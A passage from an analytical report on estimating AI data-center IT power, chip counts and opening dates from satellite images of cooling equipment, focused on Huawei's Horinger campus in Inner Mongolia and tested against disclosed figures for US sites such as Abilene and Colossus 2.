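Owners also install spare units so that they can repair one without shutting down computers. *Epoch AI's Google Council Bluffs (East)*, which covers a sister site in Iowa, reports water vapour rising from five of the seven towers at each of two buildings in January 2026. Epoch AI concluded that the buildings were running close to full capacity. If two of the seven towers are spares, counting all seven overstates the cooling in use by 40%. If only one is a spare, it overstates it by 17%. But January is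 a poor month for judging how many towers are spares, because cold air makes every tower more effective and the same buildings may need six or seven in July.

Climate affects the design of a site as well as its operation. Evaporative cooling works best in dry air and worst in humid places like Singapore, so a data center on the cool, dry plateau of Inner Mongolia should need fewer cooling units per megawatt than one in humid Guizhou. Epoch AI's regression uses features of the cooling equipment but not the weather, so without a correction it would underestimate the Inner Mongolian site's power relative to the Guizhou site's.

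The count also depends on when the satellite passed. According to Epoch AI, the VNET campus in Ulanqab had chillers at five buildings with unfinished roofs in February 2025, and one of the five was not yet working in March 2026. An analyst who estimated IT power from the chillers in February 2025 would have included five buildings before any of them was finished. An early image can also lead to an underestimate. The third building at Council Bluffs had four towers in January 2026 and seven by July, so a January count would have missed three-sevenths of its cooling.

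### Buildings with little to count

Some data centers use outdoor air directly. Fans pull it in through filters, and it passes through the servers and out again. On hot days, the building moistens the incoming air so that evaporation cools it. Microsoft's standard 48 MW design, called Ballard, works this way, and Ontiveros and colleagues show one near Phoenix, Arizona, with no cooling towers. They believe Amazon's standard buildings are similar, with slatted openings for incoming air and exhaust fans on the roof. An Amazon building in Manassas, Virginia, has 50 MW of IT power but no visible chiller, dry cooler or cooling tower, so the formula, applied literally, would estimate its power as zero. Epoch AI leaves buildings of this type out of its cooling model.

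Air cooling takes up a lot of room. Meta's older "H"-shaped data centers are much bigger than competitors' buildings of similar or higher power, partly so that the fans can turn slowly. Meta scrapped several of them during construction and replaced them with a denser design for AI. This suggests that the blind spot is smaller for new frontier clusters than for cloud computing in general. It remains, however, because Amazon uses such buildings for its own AI chips.

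When there is no cooling equipment to count, floor area is the obvious substitute. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* describes a machine-learning model, trained on sites of known capacity, that estimates missing power capacities from floor area, climate and other features. This approach is reasonable for ordinary cloud buildings, which resemble each other, but risky for AI data centers, because AI racks draw so much more power than ordinary ones that the power capacity of two halls of the same size can differ several-fold.

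Some Chinese data centers have no central chiller plant from which to estimate power. Tan and colleagues visited Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab that the wind-turbine maker Envision is building for two internet companies. Envision plans up to 800 MW of IT power there and delivered the first 120 MW in August 2026. Liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, and the campus has no central chiller plant. Tan and colleagues say this design is common in Inner Mongolia.

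A data center without chillers still has to release its heat, so there should be cooling towers or dry coolers to count. But an analyst who mistakes a dry cooler for a chiller will apply the wrong regression. The usual peak PUE will also be too high, because it allows for chiller compressors, which account for much of the gap between IT power and facility power. At Epoch AI's default PUE of 1.4, the first phase of Galaxy would need 168 MW. If fans, pumps and power conversion add only 15% to IT power, it would need 138 MW. Satellite images are little help in choosing between these estimates, because large central chillers are usually indoors.

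## Estimating chips from power at Huawei's Horinger campus

The step from megawatts to chips is a single division:

chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum sustained draw listed on the chip's specification sheet. The two overheads add the power used by the rest of the server and by other computing equipment. Epoch AI calculates the server overhead of Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other companies' servers, it uses the combined factor for Nvidia's GB200 system, 1.74. At that factor, a 900-watt chip needs about 1,570 watts of IT power, so 100 MW of IT power can run about 64,000 chips. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed relative to an H100 gives H100-equivalents.

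Estimating the number of chips from power is easy once the analyst knows the chip type, but owners usually don't disclose it. By default, Epoch AI assumes a site uses the chips its owner was acquiring about a quarter before the building opened. For example, it assumes Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two generations of Google's own chips for a Google site that opened in early 2026.

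The chips in Huawei's buildings are among the easier ones to guess, because the company designs its own, the Ascend series. Huawei (2025) told its annual conference that its engineers spent the early months of that year making sure the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C could keep up with customers' demand for inference. A Huawei building that opened in 2025 or 2026 probably contains one or both of these chips.

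### From four buildings to 81,000 H100-equivalents

Huawei's Horinger campus, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, has three zones called West, South and North. The three-storey buildings within each zone are nearly identical. Cottier and Bye counted only the West and South zones. In an image from 18 August 2026, they could see three cooling towers and several small chillers on the roof of one North building, but could make out no cooling equipment on its neighbour. Two South buildings had far more cooling towers and chillers. The North buildings are unlikely to hold many AI racks, which give off far too much heat for so little cooling.

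Sparse cooling can also mean that a building isn't finished. In February 2025, Building 4 in the South zone was structurally complete except for several cooling towers. Epoch AI reports that these were in place in an image from March 2026. But in the North zone, the cooling equipment had not changed for at least six months. Leaving the North zone out of the estimate seems right for now, although Huawei could add cooling there later.

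That left four buildings, two in each of the other zones. Epoch AI's cooling model puts their combined capacity at 286 MW of IT power. To estimate how much is in use, Epoch AI multiplies this by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger New Area, and gets 216 MW. One of the four buildings has not yet shown signs of operation, and excluding it lowers the estimate to 170 MW.

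The table gives each building's contribution, calculated by subtracting the successive totals in Epoch AI's timeline.

| Building | Zone | Running by | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 |
| Running total | | | 170 | 81,000 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (projected) | 46 | 23,000 |

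Building 5 accounts for about half of the running total and has nearly twice the power of Building 4, even though the two are in the same zone and look similar. Building 5 presumably has more or larger cooling units. If it had the same power as Building 4, the campus would have 132 MW and about 63,000 H100e.

Cottier and Bye infer which chips each building holds from what Huawei was selling four months before it opened, assuming a four-month lag between sale and use. By that rule, Building 1 has mostly 910Cs and some 910Bs, and the other buildings have only 910Cs. The three running buildings together hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

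Buildings 4 and 5 show how the formula produces these numbers. Cottier and Bye rate a 910C at about 0.76 H100e. (It is a coincidence that the occupancy rate is also 76%.) The published figures imply a chip power of roughly 900 watts, so:

128 MW / (900 W × 1.74) ≈ 82,000 chips

82,000 × 0.76 ≈ 62,000 H100e

The rating of 0.76 agrees fairly well with SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, which lists 300 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second for a system of 384 of these chips. That is 0.78 × 10¹⁵ per chip, or 0.79 of an H100.

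The four-month lag hardly affects the result, because Building 1, with its mix of chips, comes to about 450 H100e per megawatt, and the buildings with only 910Cs come to about 480. Changing the lag by a month or two would change the number of chips in Building 1 much more than its computing capacity.

The lag would matter more if it hid a change in chip generation. Huawei was mass-producing a newer chip, the Ascend 950PR, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Building 5 opened that summer. The 950 series performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, partly because Huawei made the silicon smaller, probably to get more working chips from each wafer. Epoch AI's projection for a later building at Horinger implies about 1,780 watts of IT power per 950-series chip. At that wattage, filling Building 5 with these chips would cut its computing capacity from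 40,000 to about 23,000 H100e. The real drop could be smaller, since the wattage may be too high for a chip with less silicon than the 910C, but an analyst still can't assume that newer chips would raise the total.

### What drives the uncertainty

Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, roughly a factor of two either way. Epoch AI's error rate for power, a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, gives an estimate of how much of this uncertainty comes from the cooling model. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of them are within a factor of 1.54. If this were the only source of error, the interval would run from about 53,000 to 125,000 H100e.

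The published interval is wider, with an average factor of √(141/36) ≈ 1.98 in each direction. If the errors are independent, all the other assumptions together contribute a factor F:

ln F = √[(ln 1.98)² − (ln 1.54)²], so F ≈ 1.7

The power estimate therefore accounts for about 40% of the variance on this scale, probably more than any other single assumption. The remaining 60% is split among the assumptions about the occupancy rate, the power each chip needs, the mix of chips and their performance.

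Of these, occupancy comes closest to the cooling model as a source of uncertainty. It could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 100%, a range about as wide as the cooling model's. It would also help explain why the interval extends further down (by a factor of 2.25) than up (by a factor of 1.74), since occupancy could be far below 76% but can't exceed 100%.

Cottier and Bye also check their chip count against Huawei's sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910C chips and 600,000 910B chips by the end of March 2026. If installation takes four months, only chips sold by then could have been running by August. Horinger would have about 11% of the 910Cs, a believable share for one of the largest AI sites in China.

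The test is not very demanding, because the central estimate would have to be more than eight times as high to exceed Huawei's total sales. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have the equivalent of about 185,000 910Cs, only a fifth of those sold. The sales figures are also uncertain. Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, and an error of that size would put Horinger's share between 8% and 17%.

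The check also can't reveal a mistake about the type of chip, because Cottier and Bye used the same sales data to choose it. It does test the estimated number of chips, which is based on the cooling equipment. The check would be much more useful if analysts applied it to many sites at once, since nine campuses like Horinger would need more 910Cs than Huawei had sold.

### If the chips were Nvidia's, or the racks were empty

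If the cooling estimate is right but the chips came from Nvidia, the table's 170 MW stays the same and only the hardware changes. The H20 row uses the computing per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Alibaba's Zhangbei site, and the H100 row uses the 1.4 kilowatts per chip in Patel and Nishball's example cluster. The last column uses Epoch AI's August figure for Colossus 2.

| Chips in the running buildings | H100e per MW | H100e | Share of Colossus 2 |
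|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 190 | 32,000 | 3% |
| Ascend 910C and 910B | 480 | 81,000 | 7% |
| Nvidia H100 | 710 | 121,000 | 11% |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,180 | 200,000 | 18% |

If the campus uses legally imported H20s, it could be less powerful than Cottier and Bye estimate. But the two buildings that opened in 2026 are unlikely to contain them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has confirmed that the company's share of the Chinese AI accelerator market has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026).

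Smuggled Nvidia chips could instead push the figure up. Smugglers do move these chips into China, and Epoch AI estimates how many, largely from public indictments and press reports. Filling Horinger's running buildings would take about 80,000 B200 and B300 chips, the types used at Colossus 2. A smaller number would still add about 12,000 H100e for each tenth of the power that went to them instead of Ascends.

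But Huawei has little reason to do this at its own flagship campus. It is trying to persuade Chinese companies to buy Ascends, and its documents indicate that the campus uses its "hypernode" servers, which it designed mainly for training and running large models. The risk is greater at sites where the chips belong to an internet company. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Huawei's sales record is therefore weak evidence of which chips those sites use.

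A more ordinary possibility is that many racks are empty. The estimate assumes that about a quarter are unused, but that rate is for the whole Horinger New Area, and Huawei's AI buildings may be fuller or emptier than average. With every rack in use, the three buildings would have about 107,000 H100e. At 50% occupancy they would have 53,000, and at about 34% the total would fall to the bottom of the published interval.

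The estimate for Building 5, the newest, is especially uncertain. Epoch AI judges the building to be operating because it looks complete and some of its cooling fans are turning, but neither observation shows how many servers Huawei has installed. If the building had just opened and was still nearly empty, the campus would have little more than 41,000 H100e.

Some Western observers would find that easy to believe, because reports of high vacancy in Chinese data centers are common. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) call the assumption that China's data centers are empty "lazy" in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. Even if they are right about the country overall, a single new building can take months to fill.

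### How far Horinger is behind Colossus 2

The estimate for Colossus 2 is much more certain because Epoch AI takes its chip counts from SpaceX's stock-market filing, which lists about 440,000 Nvidia chips over three phases. At roughly 2.5 H100e per chip, that gives the August estimate of 1.112 million H100e, or 14 times Horinger's capacity. Nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the Horinger estimate, whose interval ranges from 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's capacity.

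Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power in August, so the gap comes partly from the size of the sites and partly from their chips:

946 MW / 170 MW ≈ 5.6

1,175 H100e per MW / 476 H100e per MW ≈ 2.5

5.6 × 2.5 ≈ 14

Power is the larger of the two factors. Even if Huawei could replace every Ascend chip with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Horinger would have only 18% of Colossus 2's compute. To match Colossus 2, Huawei would have to build far more power capacity as well as obtain better chips.

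The comparison also depends on the numerical precision used in training. The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI's rating of 0.76 compares the two chips' speeds in 16-bit arithmetic. Most frontier training now uses 8-bit, which an H100 runs twice as fast as 16-bit. If a developer has to train in 16-bit on a 910C but can use 8-bit on an H100, the 910C has 0.38 times the speed of an H100, and Horinger has less than 4% of Colossus 2's capacity.

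Huawei's weaker software would reduce that further. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from engineers Huawei sent.

Horinger compares better with Colossus 2 on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its stored data, which often limits inference. A 910C reads 3.2 terabytes per second and a Blackwell chip reads 8. Multiplying by the number of chips at each site gives Horinger nearly 10% of Colossus 2's bandwidth. The 7% figure is a reasonable summary, but it probably overstates the campus's capacity to train a frontier model and may understate its capacity to run one.

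Both sites are still growing. If Building 2 opens on schedule in late December, Horinger will reach 104,000 H100e, again about 7% of Colossus 2's late-November total. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 351 MW and 141,000 H100e in early 2028, after Building 6 opens in the South zone.

That projection relies on a report that Building 6 can support 100,000 AI chips. Epoch AI assumes the chips will be Ascend 950s and applies the same 76% occupancy, which puts power use at 135 MW. With every rack filled, the building would need about 178 MW, compared with 110 MW for Building 5. The reported 100,000 is too high unless Building 6 gets considerably more cooling than Building 5 or its chips need less power than Epoch AI's figures imply.

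## Testing the estimates on American sites with disclosed figures

Nobody outside Huawei can easily check whether Horinger has 170 MW of running computers, but analysts can often check estimates for American sites because several parties have to disclose a data center's power. Developers file for building and air-quality permits, utilities announce how much power they will supply, and listed companies describe their sites to investors. If estimates from cooling equipment come close to the disclosed figures, analysts have some reason to trust such estimates abroad.

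Disclosed figures can be inconsistent or exaggerated. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* warns that companies have reported capacities inconsistently for the sites in OpenAI's Stargate data-center program. On 17 January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating as the first gigawatt training cluster in the world. Satellite images suggested that it had only 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, and in August Epoch AI still put its IT power slightly below a gigawatt. Stock-market filings are much better references than posts on X because a false number in a filing can bring a lawsuit.

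### How accurate the cooling model is

Epoch AI calls its estimates near-perfect in the two cases where it obtained a site's true cooling capacity (one presumably from the Omaha permit). Elsewhere it had to use another reference value, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. The model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

Two successes are weak evidence, because by the formula applied earlier to Clymer's classifier they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. They also test only the step from fans to cooling capacity, not the cooling overhead used to estimate IT power from that capacity.

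The range of 77% to 118% makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data. The largest error was higher at first, and the analysts then adjusted the model to fit the reference values and some theoretical considerations. This is a sensible way to get the best estimate for the next site, but a tuned model usually does worse on new sites than on those used to adjust it.

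Epoch AI's general error rate, a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, hints at how much worse the estimates may be for new sites. If errors follow the bell curve assumed earlier for Horinger, only about 68% of estimates should be within a factor of 1.3, the largest miss in the reference set (1 / 0.77). The chance that all the estimates would be that close is about 15% for five new sites and 2% for ten. So unless the reference set was very small, either its sites were easier to estimate than most or the tuning made the model look more accurate than it is.

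The factor of 1.4 is therefore the better guide, but it applies to Epoch AI's power estimates in general, many of which draw on permits and company statements as well as images. Estimates based on cooling equipment alone should be less accurate. The claimed accuracy is higher for the record-setting sites, which tend to be well documented. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of an Epoch AI analysis, puts its estimates within a factor of 1.3 for computing capacity and within three months for the opening date, again 80% of the time.

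### Six estimates for one building at Abilene

The best-documented test is the Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI had six sources for the facility power of each of the campus's eight buildings, some of them direct reports of power capacity and others estimates from the cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, or 1.1 to 1.5 GW for the whole campus. Epoch AI compared them and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy value, which is below the range's midpoint of 165 MW.

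In September 2026, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW. That is 103 MW of IT power per building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Until late October, Epoch AI had projected 843 MW for all eight buildings, according to its *AI data centers updates*. That is 105 MW each, and multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives the chosen figure of 147 MW per building.

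The error was only 2%, but the estimate was not a blind prediction. Crusoe, the company developing the campus, had already reported 103 MW per building, so the analysts could weigh their six sources with that figure in mind.

The more useful result for work on China is that any one of the six estimates alone would have put an analyst within a factor of 1.4 of the power each building needs. This assumes that Oracle's figure is right and the peak PUE is 1.4, which means each building needs 144 MW. The lowest estimate was then 4% too low and the highest 32% too high.

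Epoch AI estimated the power per building almost exactly but overestimated how many buildings were running. It had expected Buildings 3 and 4 to be operating by 1 April 2026, which would have doubled the campus's capacity. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, enough for only the first two buildings. Epoch AI's campus total had been double the actual figure for three weeks, and its *Changelog* records the correction.

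Part of the current total is also a projection. Epoch AI counts 824 MW at Abilene, but 206 MW of this belongs to Buildings 7 and 8, for which Oracle gave no date. Epoch AI noticed that Building 8 looked roughly the same in March 2026 as Building 3 had the previous September. It assumed that Building 3 had opened in April, seven months after September, and so estimated that Building 8 would open on 1 November. Its timeline now has Building 3 opening on 23 May, which would move Building 8 to late November.

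### Colossus, Fairwater and Prometheus

The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1 gave roughly 200 to 500 MW, consistent with a published capacity of 300 MW. This is a weak test, since any published figure in that 2.5-fold range would have agreed.

It is also unclear what the 300 MW figure measures. It equals the total that xAI, as the owner was then called, requested from the local utility, but the site also had gas turbines. If the 200,000 chips there each needed 1.4 kilowatts of IT power, like those in Patel and Nishball's H100 cluster, the computers would draw 280 MW and the whole facility 340 to 390 MW. The cooling range covers all of these numbers, so an analyst can't use it to choose between them.

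Colossus 2 is a better test because the owner's stock-market filing gives power by phase. For June 2026, Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* compares about 850 MW of IT power, estimated from cooling, with about 830 MW from the filing. The two figures are within 3% of each other, but the filing's figure covers only servers. Including other computing equipment brings IT power to 946 MW, so the cooling estimate was about 10% too low, which is still well within the claimed error.

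The worst known failure was at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where Epoch AI mistook condensers for cooling towers. The resulting estimate of 1.5 GW was about ten times the power of an Abilene building.

The mistake was obvious because the estimate was absurdly high. With a fifth as many condensers on the building, the same mistake would have produced an estimate of 300 MW, which is high for one building but possible, and it might have stayed in the database. A factor of 1.4 that holds 80% of the time does not show how large the errors can be in the other 20%, and misidentified equipment probably accounts for some of the largest.

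An accurate count of cooling units can also produce a wrong estimate if it includes buildings outside the AI cluster. Epoch AI originally included five ordinary Meta data centers and a tent-like building in its estimate for Meta's Prometheus complex. In April 2026 an industry expert familiar with the project explained that these buildings weren't part of the cluster, and Epoch AI cut the projected capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. An analyst studying a Chinese site is less likely to hear from someone who knows the project.

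### How well analysts predict opening dates

The table compares earlier dates for three American sites with later evidence. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives the permit date for Abilene. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* gives the announced date for Shackelford County, Texas, where another Stargate campus is under construction.

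| Site | Earlier date | Later evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 | March 2026 (permits); 1 April (Epoch AI) | Not online in June; delivered by 10 September | 2 to 6 months |
| Abilene, Buildings 7 and 8 | July 2026 (Epoch AI) | November 2026 (Epoch AI's estimate) | About 4 months |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, full site | September 2027 (Epoch AI) | Second quarter of 2028 (Epoch AI's projection) | 7 to 9 months |
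| Shackelford County, full campus | Second half of 2026 (announced) | November 2028 (Epoch AI's projection) | About 2 years |

Every date slipped. Epoch AI's forecasts, which drew on images of the site, missed by less than the announced date for Shackelford County did. In early April 2026, the images showed six cleared plots at Shackelford, only one with signs of construction, but the companies involved denied any delay. Epoch AI's newer projection for that site takes each building's completion date from a state filing and adds six months for installing and commissioning equipment.

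Four sets of dates are a small sample, and analysts are more likely to write about delays than about sites that open on time. SemiAnalysis accepts that delays and cancellations occur but disputes claims that they are widespread. Its data-center model forecast 1.7 GW of active power for the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2026, matching the company's guidance, because SemiAnalysis judged several sites to be on schedule.

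SynMax's *How accurate is our data center forecasting* reports a larger test, using forecasts the company made on 8 September 2025. It covers 168 projects, totalling 11 GW, that the data company IIR expected online by the end of June 2026. Where a project's reported date fell before SynMax's earliest estimate, 99% of the capacity did not come online. At SynMax's median date, the success rate was about 69%. The images were therefore very good for ruling out optimistic dates but only moderately good for predicting the right one. SynMax graded its own forecasts, and ruling out early dates is easy if most projects run late. But it made the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, which is an advantage over the tuned cooling model.

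Some disagreements about dates come from different definitions. Cleanview has Abilene's first 200 MW energized in September 2025, while Epoch AI counts only Building 1 as fully operational by then and adds Building 2 in December. Cleanview puts Amazon's New Carlisle site past 1 GW in March 2026, and Epoch AI puts it there in October. Epoch AI counts IT power. If Cleanview means facility power, its 1 GW would correspond to only 833 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2, and both dates could be right.

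Errors in dates matter as much as errors in power. The record for computing capacity at a single site doubles about every seven months, so dating a record site four months too early overstates the record on that date by a factor of 2^(4/7), or about 1.5.

### How much of this accuracy carries over to China

The physics of cooling is the same in Inner Mongolia as in Texas, but an analyst loses most of the cross-checks. Abilene had six sources for the power of each building, while the estimate for Horinger's running buildings depends mainly on the cooling model and a regional occupancy rate. Permits are scarce, and an indoor substation hides the transformers that might have provided a second estimate. If the analyst has misidentified the cooling equipment, there may be no other evidence to reveal the error.

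Unfamiliar designs should widen the error too. If they add an independent error of a factor of 1.3, the 80% range grows from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.5. The range for Horinger's four buildings, estimated at 286 MW, would then be roughly 190 to 440 MW instead of 200 to 400 MW. The factor of 1.3 is only a guess, and it doesn't account for any bias that all Chinese sites share.

Chips are harder to estimate than power. Epoch AI's log shows that on 6 November 2026 it cut its estimate for Huawei's campus at Wuhu, in eastern China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, but its power estimate only from 199 to 197 MW. The analysts had replaced most of the Ascend 910Cs in the estimate with a mixture that included about 84,000 Nvidia H20s. At Abilene, where Oracle's purchases from Nvidia are public, no change of chip has led to a revision that large.

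American construction times may also mislead, in the opposite direction from the delays in the table. Tan and colleagues report that Envision delivered the first phase of its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab within a year. The first building at Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to operation, which Cleanview called the fastest construction it had measured. But Epoch AI finds that Huawei's buildings at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation.

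### Chinese sites that could serve as a check

Galaxy is the most promising site so far. On 6 August 2026, Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026) described it as complete, with a planned capacity of 2 GW and support for a million GPUs. But only the first phase had opened, which Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* puts at 120 MW, about a seventeenth of the planned capacity. Tan and colleagues also give 120 MW, and found the rest of the campus still under construction in September.

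Epoch AI lists Galaxy at 118 MW of IT power, within 2% of Envision's disclosed 120 MW. This match isn't a successful test, because Envision's figure had been public for almost three months when the site entered operation in Epoch AI's data, and the log doesn't show how the analysts reached 118. The comparison also assumes that Envision meant IT power. If 120 MW is facility power and the overhead is 15%, the IT power is 104 MW and the estimate is 13% too high.

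VNET's Ulanqab campus could provide a cleaner check. Epoch AI bases its 221 MW estimate for the campus on images, the cooling model and the supply and efficiency of chips, and lists no company disclosure among its inputs. VNET has reported to American investors for years, and if its filings give a capacity figure for this campus, that figure would test the model on a Chinese site. Few other companies could provide such a test. Everlyn and colleagues point out that the biggest tenant of Chinese data centers files no American annual report and that several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. Published estimates of the national total differ by a factor of 15, so they can't replace figures for individual sites.

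### How to run a blind test

In a proper test, data-center owners would confidentially give a referee the installed IT power, cooling equipment, chip types and opening date of each site, and analysts would make their estimates without seeing this information. The analysts would receive dated images, the location and the owner's name, which is roughly what they would have for a site in China. The referee should avoid famous sites, whose power the analysts already know, and include some ordinary cloud buildings and unfinished halls.

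For each site, the analysts would commit in writing to the type and number of cooling units, the IT power, an 80% interval and an opening date. Only then would the referee reveal the figures and calculate

error = ln(estimated IT power / true IT power)

An average error far from zero would indicate a bias, and the spread of the errors would show how reliable a single estimate is. Recording the equipment type separately would show whether a bad estimate came from the regression or from a mistake like the one at Fairwater.

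A test on too few sites can miss an inaccurate method. Suppose the claim is that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4, and the referee rejects it if 12 or fewer of 20 sites pass. A method that meets the claim would fail this test only 3% of the time, but a method that is right for just 60% of sites would fail only 58% of the time. With 50 sites, and rejection if 34 or fewer pass, the chance of rejecting the weaker method rises to 90%. The sites should come from many owners so that the test covers a range of building designs.

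Tests on American sites alone would not show whether the estimates are accurate in China. Epoch AI already tracks the Malaysian AI data centers of DayOne, which began as the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS. These may be more similar to Chinese designs than any site in Texas is. For a test inside China, analysts could use the later phases of Galaxy, which Envision expects to finish by the end of 2027. They would have to publish their estimates for each phase before Envision announces that phase's power.

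## Telling a running data center from an empty one

Cooling equipment indicates how much power a building's computers could draw. To estimate what they do draw, an analyst needs two more numbers:

power in use = IT power capacity × share of racks filled × average load of the filled racks

A building with 100 MW of capacity uses about 61 MW at an average load of 80% and the 76% occupancy that Epoch AI assumes at Horinger. A finished building with no servers uses almost nothing but can look the same in an ordinary satellite image.

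The difference between a running data center and an empty one matters a lot in China, where a finished hall may sit empty because chips are scarce or it has no tenant. Counting an idle hall as a working one overstates what its owner can train now. Ignoring it is also a mistake, because the owner could start using it within months of getting the chips.

### Vapor, ghosts and parked cars

The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images better for tracking construction than operation, because little changes outside a data center once it is finished. Parked cars show only that staff are probably there. Cottier and Bye learned more about operation at Horinger by looking closely at the cooling towers.

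The first check was whether construction had stopped and the cooling units, backup generators and car parks were in place. This is sensible for a single building, but a campus can run while still under construction. Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’* describes dozens of gas generators running at a partly completed AI data center in New Jersey.

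Vapor is more direct evidence. When warm, damp air leaves a cooling tower and meets colder air, some of the water condenses into a visible plume, so a plume suggests that the tower is getting rid of heat. On a warm, dry day, a working tower may give off no visible plume. Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers don't evaporate water, so they give off no plume in any weather.

The third sign is a colored "ghost" around a cooling fan. Many satellites record the colors of a scene a fraction of a second apart, so moving objects have colored fringes when software combines the colors. A fan making two turns a second rotates 72 degrees in a tenth of a second, which puts its blades in a different place in each color. Analysts can't work out the fan's speed from the ghost, because a fan with eight identical blades looks the same after every eighth of a turn.

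The table shows the evidence for Horinger's four AI buildings, from Epoch AI's timeline.

| Building | Date | Evidence | Epoch AI's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 June 2025 | Complete; fan ghosts | Operating |
| 1 | 5 March 2026 | Vapor above some towers | Still operating |
| 4 | 5 March 2026 | Towers in place, but no vapor; crane over the building | Not yet at full capacity |
| 4 | 12 May 2026 | Complete; fan ghosts; cars parked in front | Operating |
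| 5 | 18 August 2026 | Complete; fan ghosts | Operating |
| 2 | September 2026 | Official notice of completion; no sign of operation | Expected to open in December |

The observations from 5 March are the most useful because Buildings 1 and 4 presumably had the same weather that day, so weather is unlikely to explain why vapor appeared above one building and not the other.

Building 4 also shows that a data center can look nearly finished long before it is running. In a February 2025 image, it lacked only some cooling towers, but Epoch AI did not judge it operational until almost 15 months later. Counting it at the time of the image would have added 45 MW to Huawei's total more than a year too early.

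Ghosts and vapor can both appear before the servers arrive, and neither shows how heavily a building is loaded. Engineers commonly test a new cooling system with load banks, electric heaters that stand in for servers. They test backup generators too. In December 2025 a drone found generators running under test at an Amazon site in Virginia, according to SynMax's *Vulcan Holiday Update*. The update judged the site built but not fully operational.

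Tests end after a while, so signs of operation seen months apart are much better evidence than a single image. Building 1 showed such signs on two dates nearly nine months apart. The evidence for Building 5, which supplies about half of the campus's estimated computing capacity, comes from only one date.

### What a thermal image records

Ordinary images record reflected sunlight. A thermal infrared sensor records the radiation that surfaces give off because they are warm. For each square metre of surface, in watts,

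emitted power = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

The temperature is in kelvins, and the emissivity is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. Concrete and most paints are above 0.9, while bare metal is much lower. A roof at 27°C with an emissivity of 0.85 emits as much as a roof at 19°C with an emissivity of 0.95. Two halls with different roofing can therefore seem to differ by 8 degrees when their roofs are at the same temperature (ignoring reflected radiation).

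The sensor measures the surfaces in its view, not the air above them, a distinction that *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) stresses for cities. At a data center, it therefore detects the coils, fans and casings of the cooling equipment but hardly detects the hot air they release. The temperature contrast is modest, as researchers at Arizona State University found that air leaves data center condensers 8 to 14°C warmer than its surroundings, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026).

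Roof temperature is a poor indicator of whether a data hall is running. In a liquid-cooled building, pipes carry most of the servers' heat to outdoor equipment and insulation blocks much of the rest, so the roof above a running hall may be barely warmer than that above an empty one.

An analyst therefore needs an image sharp enough to separate the cooling equipment from the roof. The American Landsat satellites have thermal pixels about 100 m wide. HotSat-2, which the London company SatVu launched in March 2026, has pixels of 3.5 m, so one Landsat pixel covers as much ground as about 800 of them. Each pixel records roughly the average of what is inside it:

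warming of the pixel ≈ share covered by warm equipment × extra temperature of the equipment

If chillers cover 5% of a Landsat pixel and are 14°C warmer than everything else in it, the pixel reads only 0.7°C warmer. A different roofing material could easily hide that. A HotSat-2 pixel that falls entirely on warm equipment records the full 14°C difference. HotSat-2 would struggle to separate individual chillers, because many are narrower than one of its pixels, but it should show which rows of chillers are warm.

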